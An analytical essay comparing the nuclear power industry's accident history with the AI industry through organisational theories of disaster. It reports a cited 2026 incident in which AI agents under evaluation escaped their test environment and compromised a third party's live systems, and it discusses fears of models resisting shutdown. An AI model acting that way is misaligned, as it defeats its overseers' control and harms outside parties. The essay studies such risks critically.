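# Civilian Nuclear Power and the AI Industry Compared: How Institutions Produce Technological Risk

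## The two industries and the claim that their risks are institutional

Civilian nuclear power uses controlled fission to make electricity for the public. It grew out of wartime weapons research and became a commercial business in the 1950s and 1960s. By 1986 it had had two widely remembered accidents, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The artificial intelligence (AI) industry of the 2020s builds general-purpose computer models that write, program and increasingly carry out work by themselves. Many of the people who build these models, and many of their critics, think the technology could do harm on a very large scale, and both groups often compare it to nuclear technology.

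Saarinen's conference paper *Invisible Risk* (2026) compares the post-war nuclear industry with the AI industry and identifies four shared features: technological opacity, geopolitical acceleration, weak early regulation and suppressed warning signals. Saarinen concludes from these that catastrophic failure in complex technology is "institutionally produced, not accidental". Chernobyl is the main case. The paper proposes adopting independent oversight, mandatory incident reporting and high-reliability organisational cultures from nuclear safety practice.

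The labels are broad. "Opacity" could cover both deliberate secrecy and ignorance of how a system behaves, which need different remedies. The conclusion could mean only that institutions contribute to disasters, which hardly anyone disputes. A stronger and more interesting reading is that the danger comes from how organisations, markets and states are arranged, so it would persist even if every individual involved were replaced. Saarinen attributes Chernobyl to design flaws, operator overconfidence, organisational culture and political pressure. The first two look like a technical failing and a personal one, so the stronger reading needs a further argument that institutions caused them.

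### Why a reactor stays hot after it shuts down

A nuclear power station boils water to turn a turbine, as a coal station does, but its heat comes from splitting atoms. When an atom of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons. If, on average, one of those neutrons splits another atom, the chain reaction continues at a steady rate. Engineers call this state criticality, and it is the normal condition of a working reactor. Operators lower the power by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, and raise it by withdrawing them.

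In a light-water reactor, the type that most countries adopted, ordinary water flows past the fuel and carries the heat away. The water also slows neutrons down, which makes uranium-235 more likely to absorb them. When power rises, the water heats up and becomes less dense or boils, so it slows fewer neutrons and the reaction weakens. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reactor Concepts (R-100) Training Course* (2017) treats this as a basic safety feature of American plants. The Soviet RBMK, the type at Chernobyl, lacks this feature because it uses graphite to slow its neutrons. With the graphite still in place, losing water could speed up the reaction.

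In an emergency, the control rods go in within two to four seconds and stop the chain reaction. The fragments of split atoms are radioactive, however, and go on releasing energy, known as decay heat, which operators cannot stop. Touran (2011) puts it at 6 to 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown, falling below 1 per cent within a day. For a large reactor that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, 7 per cent is 210 megawatts.

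Operators have to keep water moving through the core long after the reactor shuts down, or the fuel will overheat. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, fuel pellets average about 1,400 °F (760 °C) in normal operation. The metal tubes around them, called cladding, can suffer damage above 1,800 °F (980 °C). Above roughly 2,200 °F (1,200 °C), the cladding reacts with water and gives off hydrogen, which burns, and the fuel itself melts at about 5,200 °F (2,870 °C). All of this is called core damage. The danger is a release of radioactive material, since a power reactor's uranium is not enriched enough to explode like a bomb. To escape, the material must get past the cladding, then the sealed vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and finally the containment building, a gas-tight shell around the whole reactor. Engineers long believed the containment building would hold no matter what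 else failed, but by the late 1960s they were no longer sure of this for the largest plants.

### Nuclear power from 1946 to 1986

American law first treated atomic energy as a military secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a virtual government monopoly under a new five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and left no room for private power reactors (Walker 2000, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technical data to companies and made a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (Walker and Wellock 2024) dates the civilian era from that Act. The 1954 Act also left the AEC responsible for building weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. The country had no immediate need for the electricity. According to Walker, the hurry came mostly from fear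 of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union.

The first plants came quickly and were small. The Soviet Union connected a reactor at Obninsk to the grid in 1954, Britain opened Calder Hall in 1956, and Shippingport in Pennsylvania started up at the end of 1957. But American utilities held back, because nuclear electricity was going to cost much more than electricity from coal or oil, at least at first, and because executives worried about who would pay for an accident. In 1962 the AEC reported six "sizeable" power reactors in operation, only two of them built without government subsidy.

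The boom in reactor orders began in 1963, when General Electric offered to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money at that price but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse responded with similar offers, and the two companies together lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up 49 per cent of the generating capacity they ordered. Orders fell to 17 reactors in 1968, but these still made up 47 per cent of the capacity ordered that year.

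Public argument about safety grew as reactor orders increased, and by 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened on 19 January 1975 (NRC, *Our History*).

The Three Mile Island accident happened four years later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the sequence of events. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but the core kept producing decay heat. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, then stuck open while the instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. No gauge showed the water level over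 the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied on a different gauge, concluded that there was too much water in the system, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment held, and the roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray.

A valve stuck and the crew misread the signs, but a different crew would have sat in front of the same panel. That supports Saarinen's thesis but isn't enough by itself. A missing gauge is a design choice, and calling it institutional requires showing why the manufacturer, the utility and the regulator all found it acceptable.

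Chernobyl was a far worse disaster. The plant was about 110 km north of Kyiv. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* lists four RBMK reactors there, the newer two completed in 1983, and two more under construction. On 26 April 1986, Unit 4 exploded during a test and spread radioactive material over much of Europe.

Comparing the two accidents complicates any simple version of the thesis. The American industry also grew up with official secrecy, a race against the Soviet Union and a regulator with conflicting duties, yet its worst accident had no detectable health effects. The four features may have been weaker in the United States, or they may have been strong enough to cause an accident that a concrete building then kept from becoming a catastrophe. Evidence from Chernobyl alone is not enough to decide between these explanations, so the American record matters to the argument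 as much as the Soviet one.

### The AI industry in late 2026

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are produced by a process called training. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and it may have hundreds of billions of them or more. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of fragments takes tens of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, which few organisations can afford. In the second stage, people or other models grade the outputs, automatic checks score answers to programming and mathematics problems, and software adjusts the weights further to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

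No one writes down the rules by which the finished model behaves. Its developer, the company that trains it, learns what it can do largely by testing it. By contrast, an engineer can work out from the physics of water why a rise in a light-water reactor's power tends to limit itself.

Much of the AI industry's effort now goes into agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An agent asked to fix a bug in a program might read the code, change it, run the tests, look at the error messages and try again, possibly for hours, with nobody watching each step. An agent can delete a database by mistake, whereas a person can still decide whether to act on a chatbot's bad answer.

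Private companies do most AI development. The best-known developers are OpenAI, founded in 2015; Google DeepMind, which began as a London start-up that Google bought in 2014; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Meta and xAI also train large models in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI train them in China. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

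The commercial history is short. Google researchers published the transformer, the design used in nearly all of these models, in 2017. OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020 how much making a model larger could improve it, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which gained tens of millions of users within about two months. Agents became widely sold products around 2025. Governments began setting up AI safety bodies in 2023, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. By comparison, the United States had those six sizeable reactors eight years after the 1954 Act.

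People who worry about severe harm from AI usually have one of three things in mind:

- **Misuse:** somebody uses a model to attack computer systems, say, or to help make a biological weapon.
- **Accidents:** a model or agent does damage that nobody intended, because it errs or because its instructions were incomplete.
- **Loss of control:** a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or stop it.

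Among AI risks, only accidents have a close parallel in nuclear power. Misuse roughly corresponds to the theft of nuclear material, but loss of control has no good counterpart. The fear is that an advanced AI model might adapt to its operators' attempts to shut it down, which uranium in a runaway chain reaction does not do. AI also lacks an agreed unit of failure. Nuclear engineers can count cases of core damage per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but AI developers have not yet agreed on which events would be equivalent. Specialists also disagree about how large the risks of AI are.

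### Three comparisons that share a name

"The nuclear analogy" refers to at least three different arguments. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and found that the lessons vary widely.

Some of them compare AI with nuclear weapons and cover arms races, deterrence and the balance of power. One proposal in the review adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under this proposal, rival states could deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage AI infrastructure. Other works compare AI with the international control of nuclear technology. They study the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and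 consider whether states could monitor advanced chips as they monitor uranium. A smaller and newer group covers nuclear power as an industry, including how a state licenses and inspects a hazardous business, who pays after an accident, and how operators learn from failures at other plants. Saarinen's thesis belongs with this last group, although the race between states, one of the four features, also appears in the other two.

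These comparisons should be kept separate because an objection that is strong against one may be weak against another. According to Hatz, critics often point out that private firms lead in AI, whereas the state controlled nuclear technology in its early years. That is a serious objection to a comparison with the wartime bomb project, but a much weaker one to a comparison with the American power industry after 1954, in which General Electric and Westinghouse competed for customers and privately owned utilities ran many of the plants. Critics also say that inspectors cannot track software as they track uranium. That is a grave problem for a treaty between rival states, but a smaller one for a domestic regulator, who can demand access to a company's records and premises.

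Other objections still apply after the change of comparison. AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas a power reactor has essentially one use. Some AI developers also publish their model weights for anyone to download. No authority can recall those copies, but the NRC can order a nuclear plant to close.

The two industries are also linked commercially, because AI companies want nuclear electricity for their data centres. Guerra and Khlaaf examine how plans to fast-track nuclear projects would affect nuclear safety. Their question is about reactors, and the answer would be the same if the electricity were for another industry, such as aluminium production.

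Most authors in the group that studies nuclear power look for rules worth borrowing, and Hatz finds them fairly optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. Saarinen also recommends borrowing rules but bases the recommendation on a claim about causes, and either the recommendation or the claim could be right without the other. Mandatory incident reporting might be worth copying even if chance played a larger part in nuclear accidents than Saarinen allows. The claim could also be right about reactors while the remedies fail for AI, if the institutions that would have to adopt them are the ones that produce the risk.

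## Theories of how organisations produce accidents

Until the late 1970s, almost everyone who tried to explain technological disasters was an engineer looking for the part that had failed (Downer, *Anatomy of a Disaster*, 2010). Sociologists then began to ask why organisations full of competent people had missed the danger. Saarinen's claim needs an answer to that question, because listing the features that two industries share does not explain how any of those features leads to an accident. The sociologists disagree most about how far better management can prevent accidents.

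### Disasters that build up over years

The British sociologist Barry Turner compared the public inquiry reports on three disasters in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), and extended the comparison in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). One of the disasters happened at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966 after local people had complained about it for years.

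Turner divided the course of a disaster into six stages, listed in the retrospective *Barry Turner*. At the start, people hold accepted beliefs about hazards and take precautions to match. During the incubation period, which often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people overlook or misread them. A precipitating event then brings the hidden problems together. The disaster itself follows, then rescue and salvage, and finally a "cultural readjustment", when inquiries report and people change their beliefs and rules.

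Turner gave several reasons why people miss the signs during incubation. They may concentrate on a visible problem (which he called a decoy) that hides a larger one, or dismiss complaints from outsiders. Each person may hold only part of the information. The safety rules may be so out of date that everyone ignores them. Most people are also reluctant to fear the worst.

Turner also argued against blaming disasters on chance or a single person. Someone acting alone rarely has the resources to cause one. A large organisation carries out even its mistaken plans in an orderly way, so a wrong assumption near the top can lead to the same mistake in many places. By the time a disaster happens, Turner wrote, "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant".

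The American sociologist Diane Vaughan found a related process at NASA. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals, known as O-rings, failed in a booster rocket. A presidential commission reported that managers had launched over the objections of engineers who feared the cold, and its account suggested that the managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she began by studying the case as misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the most controversial alleged violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and concluded that the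 cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) made the term "normalisation of deviance" well known. Engineers found that hot gas had damaged an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. They applied a fix, such as the heat-resistant putty mentioned in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the shuttle came back safely. When damage appeared again, they compared it with damage the shuttle had already survived and accepted it, and later they accepted more. On the eve of Challenger's final launch, the worried engineers had to show that flying was unsafe, but they lacked the data.

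Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and the chain of command keep information from people who need it, even though nobody is deliberately hiding it. For example, a manager who reads a one-page summary of a long engineering analysis sees the conclusion but not the engineers' doubts about it.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* reports Vaughan's view that a history of decisions by politicians, engineers and managers had twice produced disaster. The two accidents are unusually good evidence for a cause that persists when the people change, because different hardware failed and different people were in charge. NASA afterwards asked Vaughan how to change its organisation, and she advised it, so she evidently thought the cause could be removed.

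The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, author of *Risk Society*, studied whole societies rather than single organisations. According to the online reference work Philopedia, he used "organised irresponsibility" to describe arrangements that divide responsibility for a risk among so many bodies that none has to answer for it in full. Suppose a reactor fails even though the manufacturer met the regulator's criteria, the utility bought a licensed design, the operators followed their training, and the regulator relied on the manufacturer's calculations. Each can truthfully claim to have done its job. Turner and Vaughan explain why a warning might not reach someone who could act on it, and Beck adds a reason why that person might not act even if it did. But his idea fits almost every modern hazard, so it is little help in predicting which company or plant will have an accident.

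### Accidents without a serious mistake

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some accidents would happen even if everyone did their job well. He came to this view while writing a paper on Three Mile Island and developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarises it. Every part of a system fails sometimes, so designers add alarms, backups and buffers. Occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, defeating the safeguards and baffling the operators. Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island, one of them in a newly installed safety device, and thought the operators could easily have handled any one of them separately. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, however rare.

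Two properties make a system prone to accidents. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts affect one another in ways that people did not plan or cannot see. The parts sit close together, share connections and feed back on each other, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect signs. In a linear system such as an assembly line, by contrast, anyone can see how a stoppage in the middle holds up the end. The second, tight coupling, means that the system has no slack. Steps follow a fixed order and cannot be delayed, and the only backups are those the designers built in.

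Perrow drew a chart with complexity on one axis and coupling on the other, and put nuclear plants in the corner where both are high. Reactor physics explains much of this. The core keeps producing decay heat while operators work out what has gone wrong, and they have to rely on gauges because they cannot see into the core. A dam is also tightly coupled, but engineers can understand how it fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take over a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

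Managers of a complex, tightly coupled system face contradictory demands. Tight coupling requires quick decisions from the centre, but complexity requires leaving decisions to the operators closest to the problem, because only they can make sense of it. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both. He wrote, in a passage that Downer quotes, that a normal accident "cannot be prevented", and he concluded that society should abandon some technologies and redesign others.

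Perrow applied his theory narrowly. His encyclopedia entry describes *Challenger*, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as "clearly avoidable". In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) blames management for both Chernobyl and Fukushima, and treats complexity and coupling as contributing factors. He thought most accidents come from ordinary, preventable failures that nobody prevents for institutional reasons: managers are under pressure to produce, investigators often have an interest in blaming operators, and the public bears costs that would otherwise fall on the company. Saarinen's main case, Chernobyl, is therefore a management failure on Perrow's account too.

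Even Three Mile Island fits the theory awkwardly. Perrow admitted that the company's staff did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, so calling this one normal rests on a judgement that trying harder would only have postponed it. *Barry Turner* records that the second edition of Turner's book, which Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death, criticised the theory's two axes as hard to use and not fully independent. In 1999, however, Wolf and Berniker found a way to measure both properties at petrochemical plants, and Perrow reports that their results supported him. But he also reported that the many system failures caused by the year-2000 computer bug stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

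### Whether good management is enough

A group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their view became known as high-reliability theory. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features these organisations are supposed to share: several independent channels for communicating and deciding, freedom for the people nearest a danger to act on it, constant training, and the study of their accidents and near misses. If staff can follow central rules in ordinary conditions and take over locally in an emergency, Perrow's dilemma has a solution. The American nuclear industry pursued something similar through INPO, the inspection body it founded after Three Mile Island.

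The choice of cases is a weakness because a good record may have other causes. According to Perrow, air traffic control became more loosely coupled once narrow flight lanes and rules for keeping aircraft apart became technically feasible, so some of its success may come from design. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the group's conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

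In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the record of the American nuclear weapons system. The system seemed a favourable case for high-reliability theory because it had strict discipline and intensive training, and no accident had ever started a nuclear war. If high-reliability theory was right, the files should have shown an organisation that caught its errors early and learned from them. If Perrow was right, they should have shown failures that interacted in unexpected ways and safety devices that sometimes added to the danger.

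Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found what his publisher, Princeton University Press, calls a hidden history of close calls. His conference abstract *Limits of safety* gives three reasons why such organisations cannot be fully safe. Backup devices often share a hidden weakness with the devices they back up, so both fail together. Tight coupling lets one failure spread quickly to other systems. People in the organisation also have their own interests to protect, which limits what they learn from accidents.

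Perrow thought Sagan's book supported his theory. A defender of high-reliability theory could reply that the precautions were good enough because no accidental war happened, but an organisation that is slow to learn from its close calls has less reason to expect the next one to end well. Sagan also changed Perrow's theory. Perrow had attributed the danger mainly to the structure of the technology, whereas Sagan added self-interest, which depends on whom an organisation rewards and for what, and managers can at least try to change that.

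### Institutional, inevitable and preventable

"Institutionally produced", "inevitable" and "preventable" are three separate claims about a danger. A danger that outlasts the people involved is institutionally produced. It is inevitable only if it would remain under any management for as long as the technology stayed in use. It is preventable if somebody could realistically make a change that removed it.

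Whether an accident has institutional causes is a separate question from whether it could have been prevented. In Vaughan's account, the *Challenger* disaster had institutional causes and was preventable. New managers under the same pressures would probably have launched too, but a reorganised NASA might not have. In Perrow's theory, normal accidents are inevitable once a plant is running, although a society can decide not to build it. Organised irresponsibility is institutional and perhaps preventable in principle, but the bodies with the power to end it may be the ones it protects. A badly made valve can be a preventable fault without an institutional cause.

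Downer adds the epistemic accident, which results from a well-founded belief that turns out to be false. He regards such accidents as neither institutional nor preventable. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage in flight. Its designers had divided the skin into small panels that would tear safely, and engineers believed that inspectors would find any crack well before it reached 40 inches, the most the design could tolerate. Laboratory tests and decades of experience supported that belief. But in some conditions, tiny cracks along a row of rivets could suddenly join into one long crack. Only one part failed, so this was not a normal accident, and Downer thinks that perfect diligence would not have prevented it.

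Epistemic accidents are more likely in highly innovative technology. They are also likely to recur until engineers correct the mistaken belief behind them, whereas the exact combination of faults behind a normal accident will hardly ever recur. AI is new enough for Downer's category to matter a good deal, because even a careful, well-run developer could have an epistemic accident. Saarinen's phrase "institutionally produced, not accidental" does not account for such accidents.

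### An AI agent on Perrow's axes

If a company uses an AI agent to fix bugs in its software and release each new version, the system to place on Perrow's chart includes the model, the tools and passwords it can use, the tests, and the staff who supervise it.

The agent system is highly complex. *The Missing Variable* (2025) classes even AI tools that only advise a human operator as complex socio-technical systems. The supervisors can read a log of what the agent did, but they cannot work out from its weights what it will do next. The agent may also write the tests that check its own code, so one misunderstanding can cause errors in both. If the company runs twenty copies to check one another, they all have the same weights and may make the same mistake, just as Sagan's backup devices shared a weakness.

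How tightly an AI agent is coupled depends on how the company sets it up. If a person reviews every change and can restore the old version, there is time to stop and more than one way to recover, so the system is loosely coupled, much like universities in Perrow's scheme. If the agent releases changes, deletes data or moves money without review, a mistake can spread within seconds and may be impossible to undo, which makes the system more like a reactor. Reactor operators cannot choose loose coupling, because decay heat continues after shutdown. For an agent, tight coupling is largely a management decision, and competition encourages companies to choose it because human review is slow and expensive. An institutional explanation of coupling therefore fits AI better than nuclear power.

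AI agents also interact with each other. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes scenarios in electricity grids and social welfare where danger arises from the interaction itself, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that complex systems are prone to rare but large cascades. Scenarios and general arguments are weaker evidence than a record of accidents. The year-2000 bug showed that failures in connected systems can stay small, although its date was known in advance and people worldwide worked to fix it beforehand.

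Perrow's theory also doesn't include an agent that looks for a way around a safeguard. In the accidents he describes, small faults combine by coincidence. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation chained security flaws together, escaped their test environment and compromised a third party's live systems. Estimates of how rarely several flaws coincide are of little use when an agent is searching for the combination.

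### Applying the theories to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues build mostly on Vaughan. They argue that AI developers simultaneously show four mechanisms from the literature on organisational failure: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Each release that passes without disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next, more capable model. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide whether to release a model. Developers also write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing employees certifying the 737 MAX on behalf of the American aviation regulator.

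Barkett and colleagues have much thinner evidence than Vaughan, who had nearly a decade of internal documents because a presidential commission had the power to demand them. They rely on published policies, public resignations and gaps between test results and behaviour in use, and they acknowledge that this evidence is also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They add that people in AI safety are far more aware of such dangers than NASA or the nuclear regulators were at a comparable stage.

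The concept of normalised deviance also fits AI less well because it assumes there is a norm to deviate from. NASA's engineers knew that O-rings were not supposed to erode, but AI has few settled standards, and a strange output might be a warning or might mean nothing. Barkett and colleagues think the lack of standards makes the danger greater, since doubtful practices become the standard. The lack of standards also makes drift harder to demonstrate.

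Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI safety research mostly treats safety as a property of the model, whereas safety engineers treat it as a property of the whole system, including people, incentives and working habits. One of their examples is a model that American healthcare organisations used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. Better predictions of spending would not have corrected this, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

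Kroll and colleagues are less convincing when they generalise. They list Three Mile Island with Chernobyl and *Challenger* as disasters whose hazards people knew about but did not act on, and call it a misconception that such events come from unforeseeable interactions. They thus dismiss Perrow's reading of Three Mile Island without answering it. They also reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and so leave out loss of control, where a property of the model could matter a great deal even in a well-run company.

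All these theories explain misuse less well than they explain accidents. Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, distinguished between dangers that arise as side effects and catastrophes that somebody intends. An organisation can make deliberate harm easier by neglecting its defences, but the attacker's aims need a separate explanation.

### What would count against an institutional explanation

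Any large organisation has files full of complaints, minor faults and overruled objections, so after an accident an investigator can nearly always find something that looks like an ignored warning. Downer notes that, before a normal accident, nothing distinguishes the fatal irregularities from a great many harmless ones. Perrow complained that investigators also rarely visit plants that had the same conditions but no accident. An ignored warning is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger if ignored warnings are more common in organisations that later have accidents than in similar ones that do not.

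The institutional explanation would be doubtful if companies with heavy commercial pressure, poor communication and weak regulators had no more accidents than other companies running the same technology, or if accident rates followed the design of the equipment across countries with very different institutions. For some accidents, the archives might show that nobody had the information needed to prevent them, and Perrow or Downer would then explain them better than Turner or Vaughan. And if a company's failures stopped when a few people left, while its rules and incentives stayed the same, those people would have been the cause.

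For AI, Barkett and colleagues propose a test that can be run before a disaster, based on how developers revise their published safety policies. If developers are learning, the revisions should follow new information about safety, and the limits on dangerous capabilities should become more precise or stricter. If they are normalising deviance, the revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's new model, and the wording should become more permissive. Barkett and colleagues leave this comparison to future work, although the revision histories are already public. A rival's release can also bring new information about safety, so researchers will have to separate the two influences.

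## Secrecy and limited understanding

Turner and Vaughan traced disasters to information that never reached the people who could have used it, usually without anyone hiding it. In both nuclear power and AI, people have also hidden information deliberately, and sometimes the information did not exist. Saarinen's "technological opacity" should therefore be divided into information that a state withholds, information that a company withholds, and aspects of the technology's behaviour that nobody fully understands.

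A law can force a ministry or a company to publish an accident report, but if a company cannot explain its model's behaviour, it will have no explanation to publish until research produces one.

### Restricted data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called "restricted data". According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the category included civilian as well as military information, and communicating such information was punishable by death. Lawyers later called it "born secret" because it was restricted from the moment of discovery, without an official having to classify it.

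American companies were among those denied access to technical data. Walker records that at congressional hearings in 1953, their representatives argued that industry could make progress only if Congress eased the limits on this data. Congress largely did so the next year. Until then, anyone who wanted to check the government's judgement of reactor hazards needed its permission to see the data.

The Act also ended wartime collaboration with Britain, which then developed its own reactors. *The story of the Windscale Piles* (Hampshire, 2022) describes two of these reactors, known as piles, which were built at Windscale on the north-west coast of England to make plutonium for bombs. The government chose air cooling because a water-cooled reactor that lost its water might force the evacuation of more land than Britain could spare.

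The piles' cores were made of graphite. Neutrons knock the carbon atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that the graphite can later release as a burst of heat. The American physicist Eugene Wigner had predicted the effect during the war. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International notes that the British built the piles before they knew about the effect.

The Act made it much harder for British engineers to ask for American data, though it's hard to say how much the data would have helped. America's plutonium reactors, at Hanford in Washington State, were cooled with water, so the British would have had to adapt whatever they learned.

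### The Windscale fire

Windscale's operators released the energy stored in the graphite by heating the pile, a procedure called a Wigner release. During the eighth release, on 8 October 1957, they heated the core a second time while parts of it were still getting hotter. The fuel overheated, and by 10 October the core was on fire. Staff eventually put the fire out with water, at the risk of an explosion. Radioactive iodine had already settled on farmland, and the authorities banned local milk.

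Sir William Penney, one of the heads of the British nuclear programme, led an inquiry that interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October. The committee concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too rapidly. It praised the response to the fire but strongly criticised technical and organisational deficiencies. David Mosey, who spent 30 years in the Canadian nuclear industry, later pointed out that the only formal written guidance for the difficult heating procedure was a memo of less than a hundred words.

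Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons on 8 November 1957 that he wanted to give "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). He presented a white paper containing a less technical version of the report on the Windscale accident. In his memorandum in the white paper, which Lord Lawson read to the House of Lords, Macmillan said that publishing the full report would not be in the national interest (Hansard, 1957). The full text became public only in January 1988, according to the abstract of its 2017 reprint, *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

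Macmillan thought the report could badly shake public confidence in the nuclear programme, and he worried about a newly negotiated nuclear agreement with the United States. When the papers came out, a spokesman for the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, told Reuters that the American agreement had been the main concern. But according to the same Reuters story, printed in the Los Angeles Times as *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, an American atomic energy team had received information from the inquiry, so some American officials knew more than the British public did.

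Macmillan also withheld the report from Sir Christopher Hinton, who by then headed the electricity industry and would be responsible for running nuclear power stations. Macmillan assured the Commons that the accident had "no bearing" on their safety. This was fair as a claim about physics, because Windscale blew air through the core and up a chimney, while the new stations circulated carbon dioxide in a closed circuit, and carbon dioxide does not feed a fire as air does. But unclear responsibility for safety and sparse written instructions could cause trouble at any nuclear plant, and Hinton had no access to the full findings on these problems.

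Secrecy also affected who got the blame, because readers who have only a summary can easily mistake an institutional failure for a personal one. Macmillan's memorandum attributed the accident partly to poor instruments and partly to "faults of judgment" by staff, although it traced those faults to weak organisation. Newspapers then speculated about culprits and named at least one person who had been absent throughout the crisis. Lorna Arnold, the Authority's historian, later concluded that the government had publicly blamed people who had acted well in an accident that had become inevitable.

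Some of the lessons did become public. According to Hansard (1958), the government published a technical evaluation in July 1958, and Nuclear Engineering International describes Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate as a direct outcome of the accident. In 1988 the energy minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the latest release of records contained nothing about the fire's causes or effects that was not already public (Hansard, 1988). He had an obvious interest in playing down the release, but if he was right, thirty years of secrecy hid less technical knowledge than one might expect.

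Information about the health effects came more slowly. In 1957 Macmillan told the Commons there was no evidence of significant harm to anyone. The first official estimate, from the National Radiological Protection Board, came in 1982 and attributed 32 deaths and at least 260 cases of cancer to the fire, according to the environmental organisation Bellona.

### The Kyshtym explosion

Eleven days before the Windscale fire became an emergency, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. According to Thomas Rabl's account on the Environment & Society Portal (2012), the tank's cooling system failed and nobody noticed. The waste heated up to 350 °C and exploded, bursting a 160-ton concrete cover and contaminating an area where 270,000 people lived. The authorities emptied and demolished more than 20 villages and made peasants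 slaughter their livestock and bury their crops. They gave no explanation, and local newspapers speculated about the northern lights.

Information may have been withheld from the Soviet power industry as well. A 1978 Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper describes an American team asking its Soviet hosts several times about reports of an accident in the late 1950s. The hosts said they knew nothing about it and that their agencies dealt only with peaceful power plants. Unless they were lying, the officials in charge of Soviet power reactors had not heard about what was then the country's worst nuclear accident some twenty years after it happened. The Soviet Union later kept known faults in the RBMK reactor secret too.

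According to Rabl, the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 from informants and aerial photographs. He writes that the agency kept quiet to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford.

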